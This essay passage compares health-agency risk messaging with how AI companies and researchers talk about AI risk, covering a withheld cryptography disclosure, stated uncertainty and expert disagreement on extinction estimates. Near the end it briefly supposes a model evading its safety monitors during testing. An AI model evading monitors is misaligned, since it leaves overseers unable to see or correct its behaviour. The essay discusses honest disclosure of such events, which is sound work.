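A flaw may endanger secrets that must stay safe for years without endangering anyone's bank account this week. But officials did not explain this, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. By Saturday an American official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

That day the two companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), saying that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest federal standards. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings, were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines", and had consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

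Openly withholding the details of a flaw in encryption is close to the acknowledged secrecy that Dennis Thompson proposed for governments. The reason for secrecy is also better than the CDC's fear that people would misread its vaccine data, because criminals and hostile governments could use a description of the flaw.

The companies also kept their request separate from the facts. They asked everyone to move to the new standards, and said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. A company that privately thought the danger was trivial would be unlikely to take on that expense.

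The reassurance is weaker, because the public has to take it on trust. The companies did not explain why a flaw that poses no immediate threat justifies such a hurried move, or what would change their assessment. They named no algorithm, so Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the flaws affected the mathematics behind its transaction signatures. The Rupture Brief reports that the price rose briefly after the statement and then fell back. The companies could have set a date for disclosing more, and asked independent cryptographers to examine the findings in confidence and report publicly on whether the reassurance was justified.

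### Which health lessons carry over

The mask advice failed mainly because officials mixed a claim about masks with a request to leave them for hospitals. AI researchers can avoid this by stating separately how dangerous they think AI is, what they would ideally want done, and what they are asking for now. Someone who favours a halt can then support a modest law without implying that it would be enough. This also answers much of Leahy's complaint without requiring everyone to endorse a halt.

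Exaggerating AI risk may achieve little. Engagious found that participants supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The firm's most persuasive script described a real event.

Speakers on AI risk can also state their uncertainty, though the benefits are less certain than in health. In the vaccine experiments, officials who gave a range usually lost no trust at first and kept more of it when the news got worse. Amodei has given a range for AI, putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Such a range is much more informative than "a serious risk", and makes it harder to accuse the speaker later of promising doom. Speakers should also give a date or a condition, such as "if companies build AI that outperforms people at everything", because a probability without one can't be checked for accuracy.

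The December statement shows that speakers can say they are withholding something without revealing what it is. The same could apply to safety tests. A company that cannot publish how a model evaded its monitors can still report that the evasion happened, how often, and who outside the company has seen the evidence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Experts disagree far more about AI than they did about vaccines. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, in answer to a related question, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The range in a vaccine announcement came from a trial and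 would narrow with more data, whereas the spread of opinion about AI reflects different arguments about something that has never happened.

It isn't clear whose estimate should count for more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety research are also the least concerned. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to read them. An honest speaker would give a personal estimate and add that many experts would give a much lower or higher one. Adding this may reduce trust, since disagreement among experts seems to damage trust more than other kinds of uncertainty do.

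The public also has few chances to check claims about AI risk. Vaccinated people could see within months that they still caught Covid, but nobody can check a prediction of extinction in time to act on the result. The break-even calculation for health messages assumed that listeners who discovered a deception would punish later campaigns. There will be no later campaigns if AI causes extinction, and if it doesn't, an honest warning of a 10% risk and a wildly exaggerated one will both look like false alarms. The threat of exposure therefore does less to keep speakers honest. Exposure would have to come from leaks, as it did in *The Wall Street Journal*'s story about AIDS, and these show what speakers privately believed, not whether they were right.

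Even when the harm is extinction, Director's exception for catastrophes covers a lie only if it works substantially better than honest alternatives, and the experiments give no reason to expect that. Extinction messages did worst in the largest ranking of subjects, so exaggerating the danger may not win support. Talking only about jobs might win support for the wrong laws. The exception looks more tempting here than in any of the health cases because extinction is the worst harm there is, but people who are frightened of extinction are also badly placed to judge whether their own lie is justified.

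Most of the evidence on trust concerns public agencies, but many people who speak about AI work for companies that sell it or groups that campaign against it. Listeners have good reason to suspect both. Speakers can earn some trust by making smaller predictions that the public can check, such as what the next models will be able to do and which safeguards will fail, and by publishing those that turn out wrong.
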